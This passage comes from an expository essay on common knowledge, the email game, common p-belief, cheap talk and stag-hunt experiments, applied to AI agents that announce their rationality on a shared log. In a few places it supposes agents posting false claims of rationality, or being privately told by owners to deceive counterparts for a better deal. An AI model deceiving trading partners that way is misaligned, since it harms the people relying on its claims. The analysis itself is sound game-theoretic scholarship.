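This result is less damaging to repeated announcements of rationality than it looks. Halpern and Moses contrast the generals, for whom no finite number of levels of "everyone knows" is enough, with the muddy children. If k children are dirty, they need k levels to work out their own state. Iterated elimination in a finite game resembles the children's problem because it also needs only finitely many levels. The four rounds in van Benthem's game require the players to be rational and to have three levels of knowledge of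 that rationality. A few confirmed messages over an unreliable channel could therefore lead Ann and Bob to (d, a), although their rationality would never become common knowledge.

### The email game

The generals fail partly because they insist on certainty. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that agents who only maximise their expected payoff can fail in a similar way. The following version of his email game has simplified payoffs.

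Ann and Bob can each launch a project or wait. Waiting earns 0. If conditions are good and both launch, each earns 10. An agent that launches alone, or when conditions are bad, loses 20. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and only Ann observes them. If they are good, her computer automatically emails Bob's, which automatically confirms, and the computers go on confirming each other's confirmations until an email goes missing. Each email has a 1% chance of going missing.

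| What the agent has seen | What it infers | Most it can expect from launching |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sees bad conditions | Launching is certain to fail | −20 |
| Bob receives no email | Conditions are bad with probability 0.990 | −19.7 |
| Ann gets no reply to her first email | Bob did not receive it with probability 0.503 | −5.1 |
| Bob gets no reply to his first confirmation | Ann did not receive it with probability 0.503 | −5.1 |

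In the third row, Ann hears nothing for one of two reasons. Either her email goes missing, with probability 0.01, or it arrives and Bob's confirmation goes missing, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Bob has received nothing and waits. Even if Bob were certain to launch in the second case, Ann's expected payoff from launching would be only 0.497 × 10 − 0.503 × 20, or about −5.1, so she waits.

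If Bob hears nothing after his first confirmation, it probably never arrived. In that case, Ann is in the position just described and waits. Bob can work this out, so he waits too. The same calculation applies after every email from the second on. When conditions are good, there is an 82% chance that at least 20 emails arrive. Both agents then know that conditions are good and have many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge, but they still earn nothing.

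A more reliable network wouldn't help. Even if only one email in a million went missing, an agent waiting for a reply would think it slightly more likely that its own last email had been lost than that the reply had.

The agents would do better with fewer confirmations, even though they would have fewer levels of knowledge. Suppose Ann's computer sends a single email and Bob's never replies. Ann can launch whenever conditions are good, and Bob can launch whenever he gets the email. Ann then expects 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and Bob, once he has the email, is certain to get 10, so neither gains by deviating.

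### Settling for common p-belief

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet offered a way to understand this difference. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. When p is below 1, this allows some doubt at every level.

When Ann sends a single email and it arrives, Bob is certain that conditions are good, and Ann is 99% sure that he received it. Both therefore give probability at least 0.99 to conditions being good and the email having arrived. The same is true at every further level, so it is common 0.99-belief that conditions are good.

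With automatic confirmations, good conditions are never common p-belief for any p above about 0.497, because each agent doubts whether its last email arrived. Launching is worthwhile only if an agent believes the other will launch with a probability q of at least two thirds, since the expected payoff, 10q − 20(1 − q), is negative for any smaller q. The single email makes the agents this confident, but the long exchange of confirmations never does.

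Common p-belief in rationality can also replace common knowledge of it. In van Benthem's three-by-three game, suppose that rational agents maximise their expected payoff. The most demanding step is Bob's rejection of b. Playing a earns him 1 more than b if Ann plays d and 2 more if she plays e, but 3 less if she plays f. He is therefore sure to prefer a to b only if he gives f a probability below 1/4. Ann's rejections of f and e require only that she give the columns Bob has discarded a probability below 1/2. Common p-belief in rationality is therefore enough to lead the players to (d, a) for any p above 3/4.

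A log that agents occasionally fail to read can meet this standard, at least in a small group. In a larger group, it is more likely that some agent has missed an entry. If each of 50 agents independently has a 1% chance of missing an entry, an agent that has read it can be only 61% sure that all the others have.

### Messages that arrive at uncertain times

Uncertainty about when messages arrive can prevent common knowledge, even if every message is certain to arrive. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) gives the example of a message that takes either one or two seconds, sent at a time the receiver does not know. Two seconds after sending it, Ann knows that Bob has it. But Bob may have only just received it, and for all he knows it was sent one second ago, so Ann might not yet know he has it. Ann therefore doesn't know that Bob knows that she knows he has it. She knows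 this a second later, but each further level of knowledge takes another second, so common knowledge is never reached.

If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so all the agents must learn this at the same moment. Gonczarowski and Moses note that, by this standard, variations in internet delay prevent any new idea in a video meeting from becoming common knowledge. They think the definition is at fault, since people sensibly act after such meetings as though everyone had heard what was said.

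Their alternative definition ties each agent's knowledge to an event instead of a common moment. When Ann sends the message, she knows that when Bob receives it, he will know that she knew its content when she sent it, and so on without end. This is possible if, in any course of history, either both events happen at some time or neither ever does.

Gonczarowski and Moses illustrate how common knowledge in the new sense is enough for coordination with an example of two generals who want to attack at sundown and must each begin preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one general learns whether conditions are favourable and sends an emissary, who is sure to arrive but may take one or two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. They do not get common knowledge in the usual sense before sundown, but they can coordinate if the first general starts preparing when he sends the emissary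 and the second when the emissary arrives. For a family of such games in which a failed attack brings an infinite loss, Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the generals can expect to gain in equilibrium exactly when they can attain common knowledge in the new sense.

For the marketplace log, their definition requires only that every agent read an entry before acting on it, however late. The order in which agents announce their strong rationality does not affect the result, so late readers would only slow the process down. But as Gonczarowski and Moses point out, the definition does not help in the email game, where an email may never arrive. Designers of the log can therefore tolerate delays, but they have to guarantee delivery.

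### Lederman's doubts

The philosopher Harvey Lederman draws nearly the opposite conclusion from these puzzles. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017), he agrees that the models of the generals and the email game wrongly predict that agents will fail to coordinate when coordinating would be rational, but he rejects the models' assumption that the agents have common knowledge of their own rationality.

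Dropping this assumption can help agents in the email game. Suppose that both agents are rational, but each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other simply launches on learning that conditions are good. Once Bob has received an email, he knows that Ann knows conditions are good. He expects at least 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from launching, so he launches. Ann does the same once she has received his first confirmation. They succeed because they doubt each other's rationality, so a log that established common knowledge of rationality would harm them.

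In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), Lederman goes further and argues that people never have common knowledge or any approximation of it. His main example is two people looking at a sailboat. He assumes that, for all each person knows, something looks slightly different to the other than it does to them. Suppose the mast looks 300 centimetres tall to Ann. For all she knows, it looks 299 to Bob. If it did, then for all he would know, it looks 298 to her. After 200 such steps, the mast looks 100 centimetres tall to someone who doesn't know that it is any taller. So Ann and Bob lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, though it plainly is. The Alignment Forum post *contra common knowledge* discusses such arguments and concludes that common knowledge never occurs in the real world.

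Philosophers disagree about how serious a threat this argument poses. Thomason treats it as a form of scepticism about knowledge, which calls for a philosophical answer rather than a technical one. Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that even ideal reasoners lack the endless list of levels in the sailboat case. But they argue that the mast's height is still public in David Lewis's sense, which requires a shared basis for the levels but not the levels themselves.

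The argument is also weaker for software than for people, because it depends on small differences in perception. Two programs that read the same log entry read exactly the same characters, and designers can add checks that their copies match. Two language models, however, might interpret a sentence such as "my choice is rational" differently. A protocol that restricted them to "yes" or "no" under a fixed definition would make such differences less likely.

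### Messages that reach only some of the agents

Agents often communicate in pairs or small groups. Witzel and colleagues work out which strategies players can still eliminate when each message about a player's preferences goes only to a particular group. The message becomes common knowledge within that group, and outsiders learn nothing from it.

One of their examples has three players, here called Ann, Bob and Carol.

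| Player | Actions | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Up, Down | Down, whatever the others do |
| **Bob** | Left, Right | Left if Ann plays Up, Right if she plays Down |
| **Carol** | A, B | B if Bob plays Left, A if he plays Right |

If everyone hears every message, elimination leaves a single outcome. Ann rules out Up, so Bob rules out Left, so Carol rules out B.

Now suppose the players can talk only in pairs, and every pair has exchanged all its information. Ann has told Bob and Carol that she prefers Down, and Bob has told Carol what he prefers. Carol knows that Ann will play Down and that Bob would play Right if he knew this. But Carol did not witness Ann's conversation with Bob, so she doesn't know whether he knows. Although she knows everyone's preferences, she cannot rule out Left for Bob, and therefore cannot rule out B for herself.

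Halpern and Moses make the same point about the muddy children. If the father had privately told each child that somebody was dirty, the children would have learned nothing useful.

Pairwise messages are sometimes enough to reach the same outcome as ordinary elimination. In another example by Witzel and colleagues, Bob and Carol each have a dominated action, and only Ann's choice depends on what the others do. Bob and Carol each tell Ann about their preferences, and she combines the two messages to reach that outcome. The outcome is still not common knowledge, since Bob hasn't heard what Carol told Ann.

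Witzel and colleagues prove that restricting communication in this way never leads players to eliminate a strategy that would survive ordinary elimination, though missing messages can leave them with strategies that ordinary elimination would remove. They also prove that their procedure eliminates a strategy exactly when its owner knows enough to work out that it is dominated. These results assume that players can describe only their own preferences. If Bob could forward Ann's message to Carol, Carol would know that he had received it and could rule out B. Witzel and colleagues leave such forwarding for later work. Posting to a shared log has the same effect without forwarding, so it is a safer choice for designers than private channels, even if every private message arrives.

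### A proposed test with language models

Tianqi Song and three co-authors propose an experiment in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Several language-model agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key, and have to unlock a door at the same moment. Every agent can see a shared log of all their messages.

Under the proposed definition, the agents have approximate common knowledge of the key's colour when they agree about the colour and about one another's beliefs, have exchanged acknowledgements such as "I know that you know", and have kept their beliefs unchanged for at least three turns. The proposal compares agents that chat freely, agents instructed to state their own beliefs, and agents instructed to also state what the others believe and acknowledge it.

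Song and colleagues predict that the instructions to acknowledge one another's beliefs will work best, with at least 90% agreement, but they report no data.

Even a success would provide little evidence that agents can learn of each other's rationality this way. The agents would be sharing the colour of a key, which they can check by exploring, but they have no comparable way to check how another agent reasons. The three conditions also test only a couple of levels of belief, and a language model can write "I know that you know" without having any such belief. If every agent reliably reads the whole transcript and knows that the others do, that is a better reason to expect common knowledge of its contents than any number of written acknowledgements.

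## The view that the announcements are steps in each agent's own reasoning

Van Benthem prefers to read his own theorem as describing reasoning in which nobody sends anything, so lost messages, private channels and lies aren't a problem. The muddy children answer their father in real time, but the players of a game announce their rationality in what he calls "reflection time", and each player carries out the whole conversation in their own head. Pacuit, in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games* (2015), calls the word "announcement" misleading because he isn't modelling any communication before play. He treats an announcement as just a statement that the players add to what they already accept.

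In van Benthem's three-by-three game, Ann assumes Bob is rational, so she crosses out c. She assumes he expects the same of her, so she crosses out her own f. Two more steps remove b and e, and she plays d. Bob works through the same steps on his own and plays a.

The same worlds disappear in the same order as with the marketplace log. But Ann has now heard nothing from Bob, whereas with the log she crossed out c because he had posted "yes" when he might have had to post "no".

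### Reaching the same model without a message

The case for virtual announcements is strongest when the agents reason alike. Iterated elimination is a calculation from the payoff matrix, so two agents that do it correctly get the same answer. Neither has to see the other's working, and neither can lie about it, because they make no claims to each other. They also don't have to delete strictly dominated strategies in the same order, since the order doesn't affect the result in a finite game.

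Getting the same answer does not give Ann and Bob common knowledge. Ann also has to know that Bob has done the calculation, that he knows she has, and so on. Pacuit raises this problem for a similar process in games where players move in turn, asking "what justifies both players deliberating in this way" to reach a common model. The question applies equally to matrix games.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoids the problem by assumption. In his model of deliberation, which Pacuit describes, each player starts with a provisional probability for each of their own actions. Each player works out what each action would earn against the other player's probabilities, shifts some probability towards the actions that do better than their current mix, and repeats this until nothing changes. Skyrms assumes that the starting probabilities and the rule for shifting them, which is the same for both players,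 are common knowledge, and that each player can reproduce the other's calculations. The probabilities after each round are then common knowledge too. When the process stops, the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

In Pacuit's Battle of the Sexes example, Ann prefers the first of two places and starts with a 0.2 probability of going there, while Bob prefers the second and starts with a 0.1 probability of going there. Ann's expected payoff is 1.8 from the first place and 0.1 from the second, and Bob's is 0.2 from the first and 1.6 from the second. If they acted at once, each would go to their preferred place and they would miss each other, but they keep deliberating. With a cautious version of the rule, the probabilities rise to about 0.22 and 0.12 after one round, and eventually both players settle on the first place.

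The game is symmetric, so if the two starting probabilities were swapped, both would settle on the second place. Suppose Ann reasons from the original pair and Bob from the swapped pair. Neither makes a mistake, but Ann goes to the first place and Bob to the second, and both earn nothing. Agents who deliberate in Skyrms's way therefore need the same starting point as well as the same rule. Iterated elimination is less demanding because it always starts from the full matrix, but each agent still has to know that the other is using it.

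### Lewis's reasons to believe

David Lewis's account of common knowledge suggests how agents could get all these levels of knowledge from a finite basis. Pacuit's lectures *Models of Strategic Reasoning* (2012) present a version by the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, which distinguishes believing something from having reason to believe it. An agent has reason to believe whatever follows by the rules of reasoning it accepts, even if it has never drawn the conclusion. Anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic has reason to believe that 618 × 377 = 232,986, but most people have no firm belief about it.

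Let A be some state of affairs, such as the student's remark that the instructor will be late. A indicates F to Ann if her reason to believe that A holds also gives her reason to believe F. A group has common reason to believe F if four conditions hold:

1. If A holds, every agent has reason to believe that it does.
2. A indicates to every agent that the others have reason to believe that A holds.
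3. A indicates F to every agent.
4. If A indicates something to one agent, that agent has reason to believe that A indicates it to the others.

Conditions 1 and 3 give Ann reason to believe F. By condition 4, she has reason to believe that A indicates F to Bob. By condition 2, A indicates to her that Bob has reason to believe that A holds. Together, these imply that A indicates to her that Bob has reason to believe F. Because A indicates this to Ann, condition 4 applies to it too, and the next level follows in the same way.

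For virtual announcements, A might be the fact that two agents of the same design face the same published matrix, and F the statement that neither will play a strictly dominated strategy. Conditions 1, 2 and 4 are plausible if both agents know about the shared design and the matrix. Condition 3 is harder to meet, because it requires the shared design to be a reason to expect rational choices.

### Accepted, rejected and undecided strategies

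Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, apply Lewis's approach to rationality itself. They give all players access to a shared body of reasoning, called common reason, which has explicit premises, including a standard of rational choice, and explicit rules of inference. They contrast this with Aumann's 1987 model, in which the players already know which strategies can be played. Aumann's model leaves out the steps by which they could have found this out.

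Once the steps are explicit, common reason may establish that a rational player can choose a given strategy, that a rational player cannot, or neither. Cubitt and Sugden turned this idea into a procedure, which Pacuit explains. In each round, a player's strategy is accepted if it maximises expected payoff under every belief the player may still hold, and rejected if it does so under none. All other strategies remain undecided. In the next round, players may hold only beliefs that give positive probability to every accepted strategy and zero probability to every rejected one.

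In van Benthem's three-by-three game, this procedure gives the same result as the announcements. It rejects c, f, b and e in turn, and it accepts a when it rejects b, and accepts d when it rejects e. In the following example from Pacuit's paper, the results differ.

| | Bob plays l | Bob plays r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays u** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann plays m1** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann plays m2** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
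| **Ann plays d** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

The first round accepts l, because r never earns Bob more, and rejects d, because u always earns Ann more. Bob must now give d zero probability. Without d, his two strategies earn the same, so the second round accepts r as well. Ann must now give l positive probability, and m1 could match u only if r were certain, so the second round also rejects m1. Nothing changes after that, because u is better for Ann if she gives l a probability below one half, and m2 is better if she gives it a probability above one half.

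Bob's reasoning is complete because both of his strategies are equally good and he can pick either, but Ann's is incomplete because she can't use common reason to work out which one he will pick. Repeated announcements of weak rationality would remove only d and leave six worlds, without distinguishing between Ann's position and Bob's. An AI agent could use this distinction to tell when more reasoning won't help and it needs a message or other outside information.

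### Copies of one model

Suppose Ann and Bob, the purchasing agents, run on the same language model, and both know this. Ann could reason that Bob will conclude whatever she concludes about the matrix, because the same program reasons for both. She wouldn't have to trust anything Bob says or inspect how he thinks. Since Bob could reason the same way about her, the argument seems to support every level of knowledge at once.

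But even copies get different prompts. Ann's tells her to choose a row and Bob's tells him to choose a column, so she can't treat her conclusion about what to play as a sample of his. She has to work out what she would do in his place. This works only if the model reaches the same conclusion about c when choosing for Bob as when predicting his choice. It fails if Bob's owner has privately told him to favour a particular supplier, because he is no longer playing for the published payoffs.

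Cubitt and Sugden discuss a model by the economist Ken Binmore in which each player is a computing machine that tries to simulate the others before choosing. If Ann and Bob were such machines, Ann's simulation of Bob would have to include his simulation of her, and so on forever. Binmore took this regress to show that perfect rationality is unattainable. Iterated elimination avoids the regress in finite games. In van Benthem's game, Ann's reasoning goes back only as far as Bob's rejection of c, which doesn't depend on his beliefs about her.

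Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can reach different conclusions from the same prompt. "The same reasoning" therefore has to mean reaching the same verdict on each strategy often enough, rather than producing the same text. In van Benthem's game the copies don't have to agree every time, since common p-belief in rationality is enough for any p above 3/4.

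Ann's own run is weak evidence of how often her copies reject c. If she initially considers every frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after one run that rejects c, she should expect another copy to reject it with probability 2/3. This rises to 3/4 after two such runs and 4/5 after three. She would therefore need at least three runs to pass the threshold, and they would have to use Bob's prompt. These runs would support only her belief about Bob's verdict on c. For the higher levels, each agent also needs reason to think that the other has evidence this good. Experiments are needed to determine how well today's language models predict their copies.

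Copies can also make the same mistake. If Ann and Bob both misread the matrix and think that c beats a, Ann will correctly predict that Bob plays c, but neither will have learned that the other is rational. A shared design lets agents predict each other, but they need separate evidence that the design produces sound reasoning.

If the copies are too similar, van Benthem's theorem no longer applies, because it assumes the full matrix. Two copies that play the Prisoner's Dilemma with identical prompts and no randomness must choose the same action, so only two of the four worlds are possible. Announcing weak rationality removes the world where both cooperate, because each player there would earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting while the other still cooperated. But a copy that expects the other to match whatever it does would compare 2 from joint cooperation with 1 from joint defection, and cooperate.

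### Whether the reasoning is circular

An obvious objection is that virtual announcements assume what they are supposed to produce. Each time Ann crosses out a strategy, she relies on a further layer of mutual confidence in rationality that the process did not produce. By the end, she has used every layer the game requires.

Proponents concede much of this. Pacuit writes that the similar process for games in which players move in turn is correct because it assumes common knowledge of rationality. Van Benthem, Pacuit and Roy write in *Toward a Theory of Play* (2011) that solution methods for such games "are not neutral, they encode significant assumptions about players". The assumption is easy to miss in the formal model because rationality is common knowledge in the final model but not in the initial one, so the players seem to have learned it. But each update removes the worlds where someone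 is irrational, and the model doesn't explain why the players are entitled to discard them.

The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a related difficulty about an agent's view of its own choice, which Pacuit covers in his lectures. Suppose that Ann can work out which of her options are rational and is certain that she will choose one of them. She is then already certain that she won't choose an irrational option, so the irrational ones are no longer options for her, and a principle against choosing them is useless. Levi's solution is that agents should not take their own future rationality for granted while they deliberate, but common knowledge of rationality requires them to do so. Van Benthem's models avoid the difficulty because the players have already chosen, but this means that the virtual conversation isn't how they decide what to do.

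The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the process does need a starting assumption but isn't pointless. Multiplying 618 by 377 adds nothing to the rules of arithmetic, yet whoever does it learns the product. Similarly, Ann and Bob may have reason to believe that they will end at (d, a) long before either believes it. The statistician Leonard Savage noted in 1967 that, under standard decision theory, someone who bets on a remote digit of π has to calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Real agents have to work out what follows from their assumptions before they can use it.

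This reply explains how agents derive consequences from the assumption, but not why they should make it. Common reason takes its standard of rationality as given, and an agent can accept that it should never play a dominated strategy and still play one by mistake, just as people who accept the rules of arithmetic sometimes get sums wrong. If Ann doubts that Bob is rational, reasoning privately from the assumption that he is rational will not remove her doubt. The objection is weakest when the agents are copies, because what Ann knows about her own design gives her some independent evidence about Bob.

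### When the reason for a deletion disappears

So far the agents have deleted only strictly dominated strategies. It seems just as sensible to delete weakly dominated ones, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. But deleting them creates a puzzle for virtual announcements, as Pacuit illustrates with this game.

| | Bob plays l | Bob plays r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays u** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
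| **Ann plays d** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Ann's u weakly dominates d, because both earn her 1 against l and u earns more against r. If Bob therefore rules out d, he earns 1 from l and 0 from r, so he plays l. Ann can work this out and rule out r. But her only reason to avoid d was that Bob might play r, and now she is certain that he won't. Bob rejected r because he was sure that she would avoid d, and he can no longer be sure of that.

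Strict dominance doesn't cause this trouble, because later deletions never undo the reason for an earlier one.

The puzzle is also less serious for real messages. Suppose Ann has privately chosen u and posts on the log that nothing weakly dominates her choice. She could not have posted this truthfully if she had chosen d. When Bob's next post rules out r, her earlier post is still true of the choice she made. With virtual announcements, Bob can rely only on Ann's reasons, which by then no longer hold.

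The economist Larry Samuelson, who introduced this game in 1992, traced the puzzle to a conflict between caution and common knowledge. A cautious player avoids weakly dominated strategies because the opponent might do anything that hasn't been ruled out. Suppose Ann and Bob had common knowledge of what a cautious player might choose. If Bob might choose r, Ann must choose u, so Bob would choose l, not r. If Bob would never choose r, Ann might choose d, and then Bob might choose r after all. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so in this game there cannot be common knowledge that the players are cautious.

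Cubitt and Sugden's procedure stays consistent by drawing fewer conclusions. It accepts u in the first round because u is a best choice under every belief about Bob. It doesn't reject d, because d is equally good if Ann is certain that Bob will choose l. Bob now has to give u some probability, but this doesn't settle whether l or r is better for him, so the procedure stops with d, l and r undecided.

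Halpern and Pass summarise a solution by Adam Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Jerome Keisler (2008) that keeps the deletions. Players treat a deleted strategy as still possible, but infinitely less likely than the others. Ann's main hypothesis is that Bob plays l, which makes u and d equally good. Her secondary hypothesis is that he plays r, which makes u better, so she still has a reason to avoid d at the end of the process. Brandenburger and colleagues show that the strategies that survive a given number of rounds are those chosen by players with the same number of levels of this kind of belief. Their proof requires a model with uncountably many worlds that includes every possible type of player.

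Halpern and Pass use only ordinary probabilities and finite models. They set one test per round. To pass a test, a player must choose optimally, believe that the others pass the previous test, and give some probability to every strategy that would pass that one. A strategy survives a given number of rounds if it passes every test so far. Ann's strategy d fails the first test, because she prefers u if she gives r any probability. It passes the third test, where she is certain that Bob plays l, but stays deleted only because it failed earlier.

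So Halpern and Pass identify the right strategies without giving Ann a single set of beliefs that explains all the deletions. Ranked beliefs do provide one, which makes them closer to reasoning an agent could carry out itself. But Ann then has to keep treating r as possible, so she never comes to know that Bob won't play it.

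## The view that an unverified claim of rationality proves nothing

A faulty agent can post "yes" on the marketplace log as easily as a rational one. It may have misread the payoffs and believe its own claim, or its owner may have told it to say whatever gets the best deal. Hearers see the same "yes" in every case. Sceptics conclude that hearers are not justified in discarding the worlds where the speaker is irrational, and iterated elimination cannot start until those worlds are discarded.

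The theorem doesn't answer this objection, because van Benthem normally lets players say only what they know to be true. Pacuit describes a public announcement as information from a source that the agents treat as infallible. *What will they say?* (2011) gives each agent a goal and examines which announcements it would choose, but announcements in this logic are truthful by definition.

### What a false claim costs

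How much a false claim matters depends on the payoffs. Here again is van Benthem's first game, with Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob plays a | Bob plays b | Bob plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays d** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann plays e** | 0, 2 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann plays f** | 0, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

Suppose a fault has led Bob to pick c, which is strictly dominated, but he posts "yes" in every round. Ann trusts him, works through the elimination and plays d. She gets 1, but f would have earned her 2.

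Suppose Ann thinks that Bob plays a with probability p and c otherwise. She expects 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from d and 2(1 − p) from f. So d is better than f if p exceeds 1/3, and e is never better than d. Ann can sensibly play d even if she thinks Bob is more likely to be faulty than not, because she loses 1 by wrongly trusting him and 2 by wrongly distrusting him. If d instead earned her −20 against c, the elimination would run exactly as before, but she would need p to exceed 11/12.

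The game also gives Bob reasons to lie. If he is going to play c, he earns 1 when Ann plays d and nothing when she plays f, so he does better if she thinks he is rational. If he is rational, he does better if she thinks he isn't. If Ann expected c, she would play f, and Bob could then play b and earn 4 instead of the 3 he gets at (d, a). To make her expect c, he would have to post a false "no". Ann therefore can't take either answer at face value.

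### When cheap talk is credible

Economists call messages like these cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the term for messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified, but may still change what the listener believes. They argue that such messages can have value, because a misinformed listener may do something that also hurts the speaker.

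In their example, a company called Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. Her payoff is listed first.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **High ability** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low ability** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally wants the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it exactly when it is true.

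They then change one number so that a low-ability Sally would earn 2 in the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors her work closely. Sally will now claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

The claim "I am rational" often resembles this second case. An agent looking for business in the marketplace wants others to consider it competent whether or not it is. The claim is more credible when a faulty agent knows that it is faulty and that a partner's misplaced confidence would hurt it. But many faulty agents don't know they are faulty, and an agent that believes its own false claim has no incentive to withhold it.

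Between these extremes, talk can carry some information if it is vague enough. Farrell and Rabin describe a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which Sally wants to seem somewhat more able than she is, but not so able that she gets work she can't do. She would exaggerate any precise figure. But if Rayco only distinguishes a few broad levels of ability, claiming the next level up may exaggerate her ability more than she wants. Similarly, an agent's claim to belong to a broad class of reliability might be credible when a claim of an exact error rate would not be.

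Even when nobody has a reason to lie, theory doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, she may as well talk at random, in which case Rayco is right to ignore her. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin note that ignoring all talk is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. So even agents that already had this common knowledge would not have to believe one another's announcements.

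Farrell and Rabin consider the babbling equilibrium in the first example absurd. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This is a reasonable account of how listeners should treat an agent's claim to be rational, but it makes the claim's credibility depend on the speaker's incentives, which the listener may not know.

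### Promises in a stag hunt

Agents can also talk about what they plan to do. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. "I will cooperate" is not self-committing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the speaker does better by defecting whatever the listener does. It isn't self-signaling either, because a player who intends to defect also wants the other to cooperate.

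The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. They need each other to catch a stag, but either can catch rabbits alone.

| | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Ann hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Announcing rationality rules out neither action here, because each player does best by matching what the other does. To get 9 each, Ann and Bob need some assurance about what the other will do. If Bob hunts stag with probability q, Ann expects 9q from hunting stag and 8q + 7(1 − q) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if q exceeds 7/8.

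Suppose Ann says she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing, since she would want to hunt stag if she thought Bob believed her. But Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that she would want Bob to hunt stag even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then earn 8 instead of 7. She would therefore make the promise either way. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

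His argument assumes that Ann is rational and that Bob can work out her incentives. It therefore applies even when neither is faulty, and agents that reason better have more cause to doubt the promise.

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument is strong but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. In an earlier paper, Farrell suggested that it matters whether Ann speaks before or after choosing her action. If she has already chosen, he finds Aumann's criticism compelling. If she speaks first, the matter is less clear, because she may expect Bob to believe her, and stag is then her best choice.

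Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both orders with 252 people in Barcelona. In the stag hunt sessions, players earned 90 points each if both cooperated and 70 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, and the other earned 80. In the sessions with messages, one player in each pair sent a written statement of what they would play.

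Both players cooperated in 86% of pairs when senders wrote the message before choosing, in 38% when senders had to choose first and everyone knew it, and in 16% when there were no messages. Of the six groups in which senders chose first, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon almost stopped cooperating, and two remained mixed. In Charness's most conservative statistical test, cooperation in these groups did not differ significantly from cooperation in the groups without messages.

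As a check, he ran a Prisoner's Dilemma in which senders promised to cooperate 71 times out of 90 but kept the promise only 7 times, and receivers mostly didn't believe them. So his subjects did not generally feel bound by written promises, and they believed promises only when the payoffs gave them some reason to.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, report results closer to Aumann's prediction. According to Charness, both players in their experiment sent messages, and they announced the cooperative action 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, which was still more than the 19% without messages. When Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player send a message, both players cooperated in 84% of pairs. He leaves open whether the difference comes from the number of speakers, the written messages or the subjects.

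These experiments refute the strongest sceptical claim, that a message anyone might send can't change what people reasonably do. They are less encouraging for the marketplace log, where each agent chooses an action before posting, as van Benthem's players do. Farrell accepts Aumann's criticism when the choice comes first, and people cooperated much less in that order.

### What repetition adds

If one claim of rationality is weak evidence, one might hope that many claims add up. Suppose Ann gives probability 0.8 to Bob being rational, and that a rational Bob always says he is. Let r be the probability that a faulty Bob makes the same claim on any one occasion. If he decides afresh each time, Bayes' rule gives her probability after n claims as

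0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × rⁿ)

If faulty agents always make the claim, r is 1 and the result is 0.8 for every n. Ann expected to hear the claim whichever kind of agent Bob was, so hearing it a thousand times doesn't change her probability. If r is 0.9, one claim raises her probability to about 0.82 and ten raise it to about 0.92.

The second result depends on the faulty agent's claims being independent, which is doubtful because most faults persist. An agent that has misread the matrix will keep misreading it, and one whose training taught it to call itself rational will do so whenever asked. A deceptive agent follows the same policy each time. The randomness in a language model's output might make some claims vary, but an agent that can read its own earlier posts may stay consistent with them.

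The table shows how much this matters. In the last three rows, a randomly chosen faulty agent has the same 0.9 probability of making the first claim.

| How faulty agents behave | After 1 claim | After 10 claims | After 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them always make the claim | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Each makes it with probability 0.9, independently each time | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| Half always make it, and half make it with probability 0.8, independently each time | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
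| Nine in ten always make it, and the rest never do | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the last row, the first claim rules out the few faulty agents that would have stayed silent, and later claims rule out no others. If Ann doesn't know which row describes Bob, she can't infer much from the number of his claims.

Van Benthem's theorem assumes from the start that Ann is completely confident that Bob speaks truthfully. Repeating the announcement removes further worlds, but it doesn't raise that confidence.

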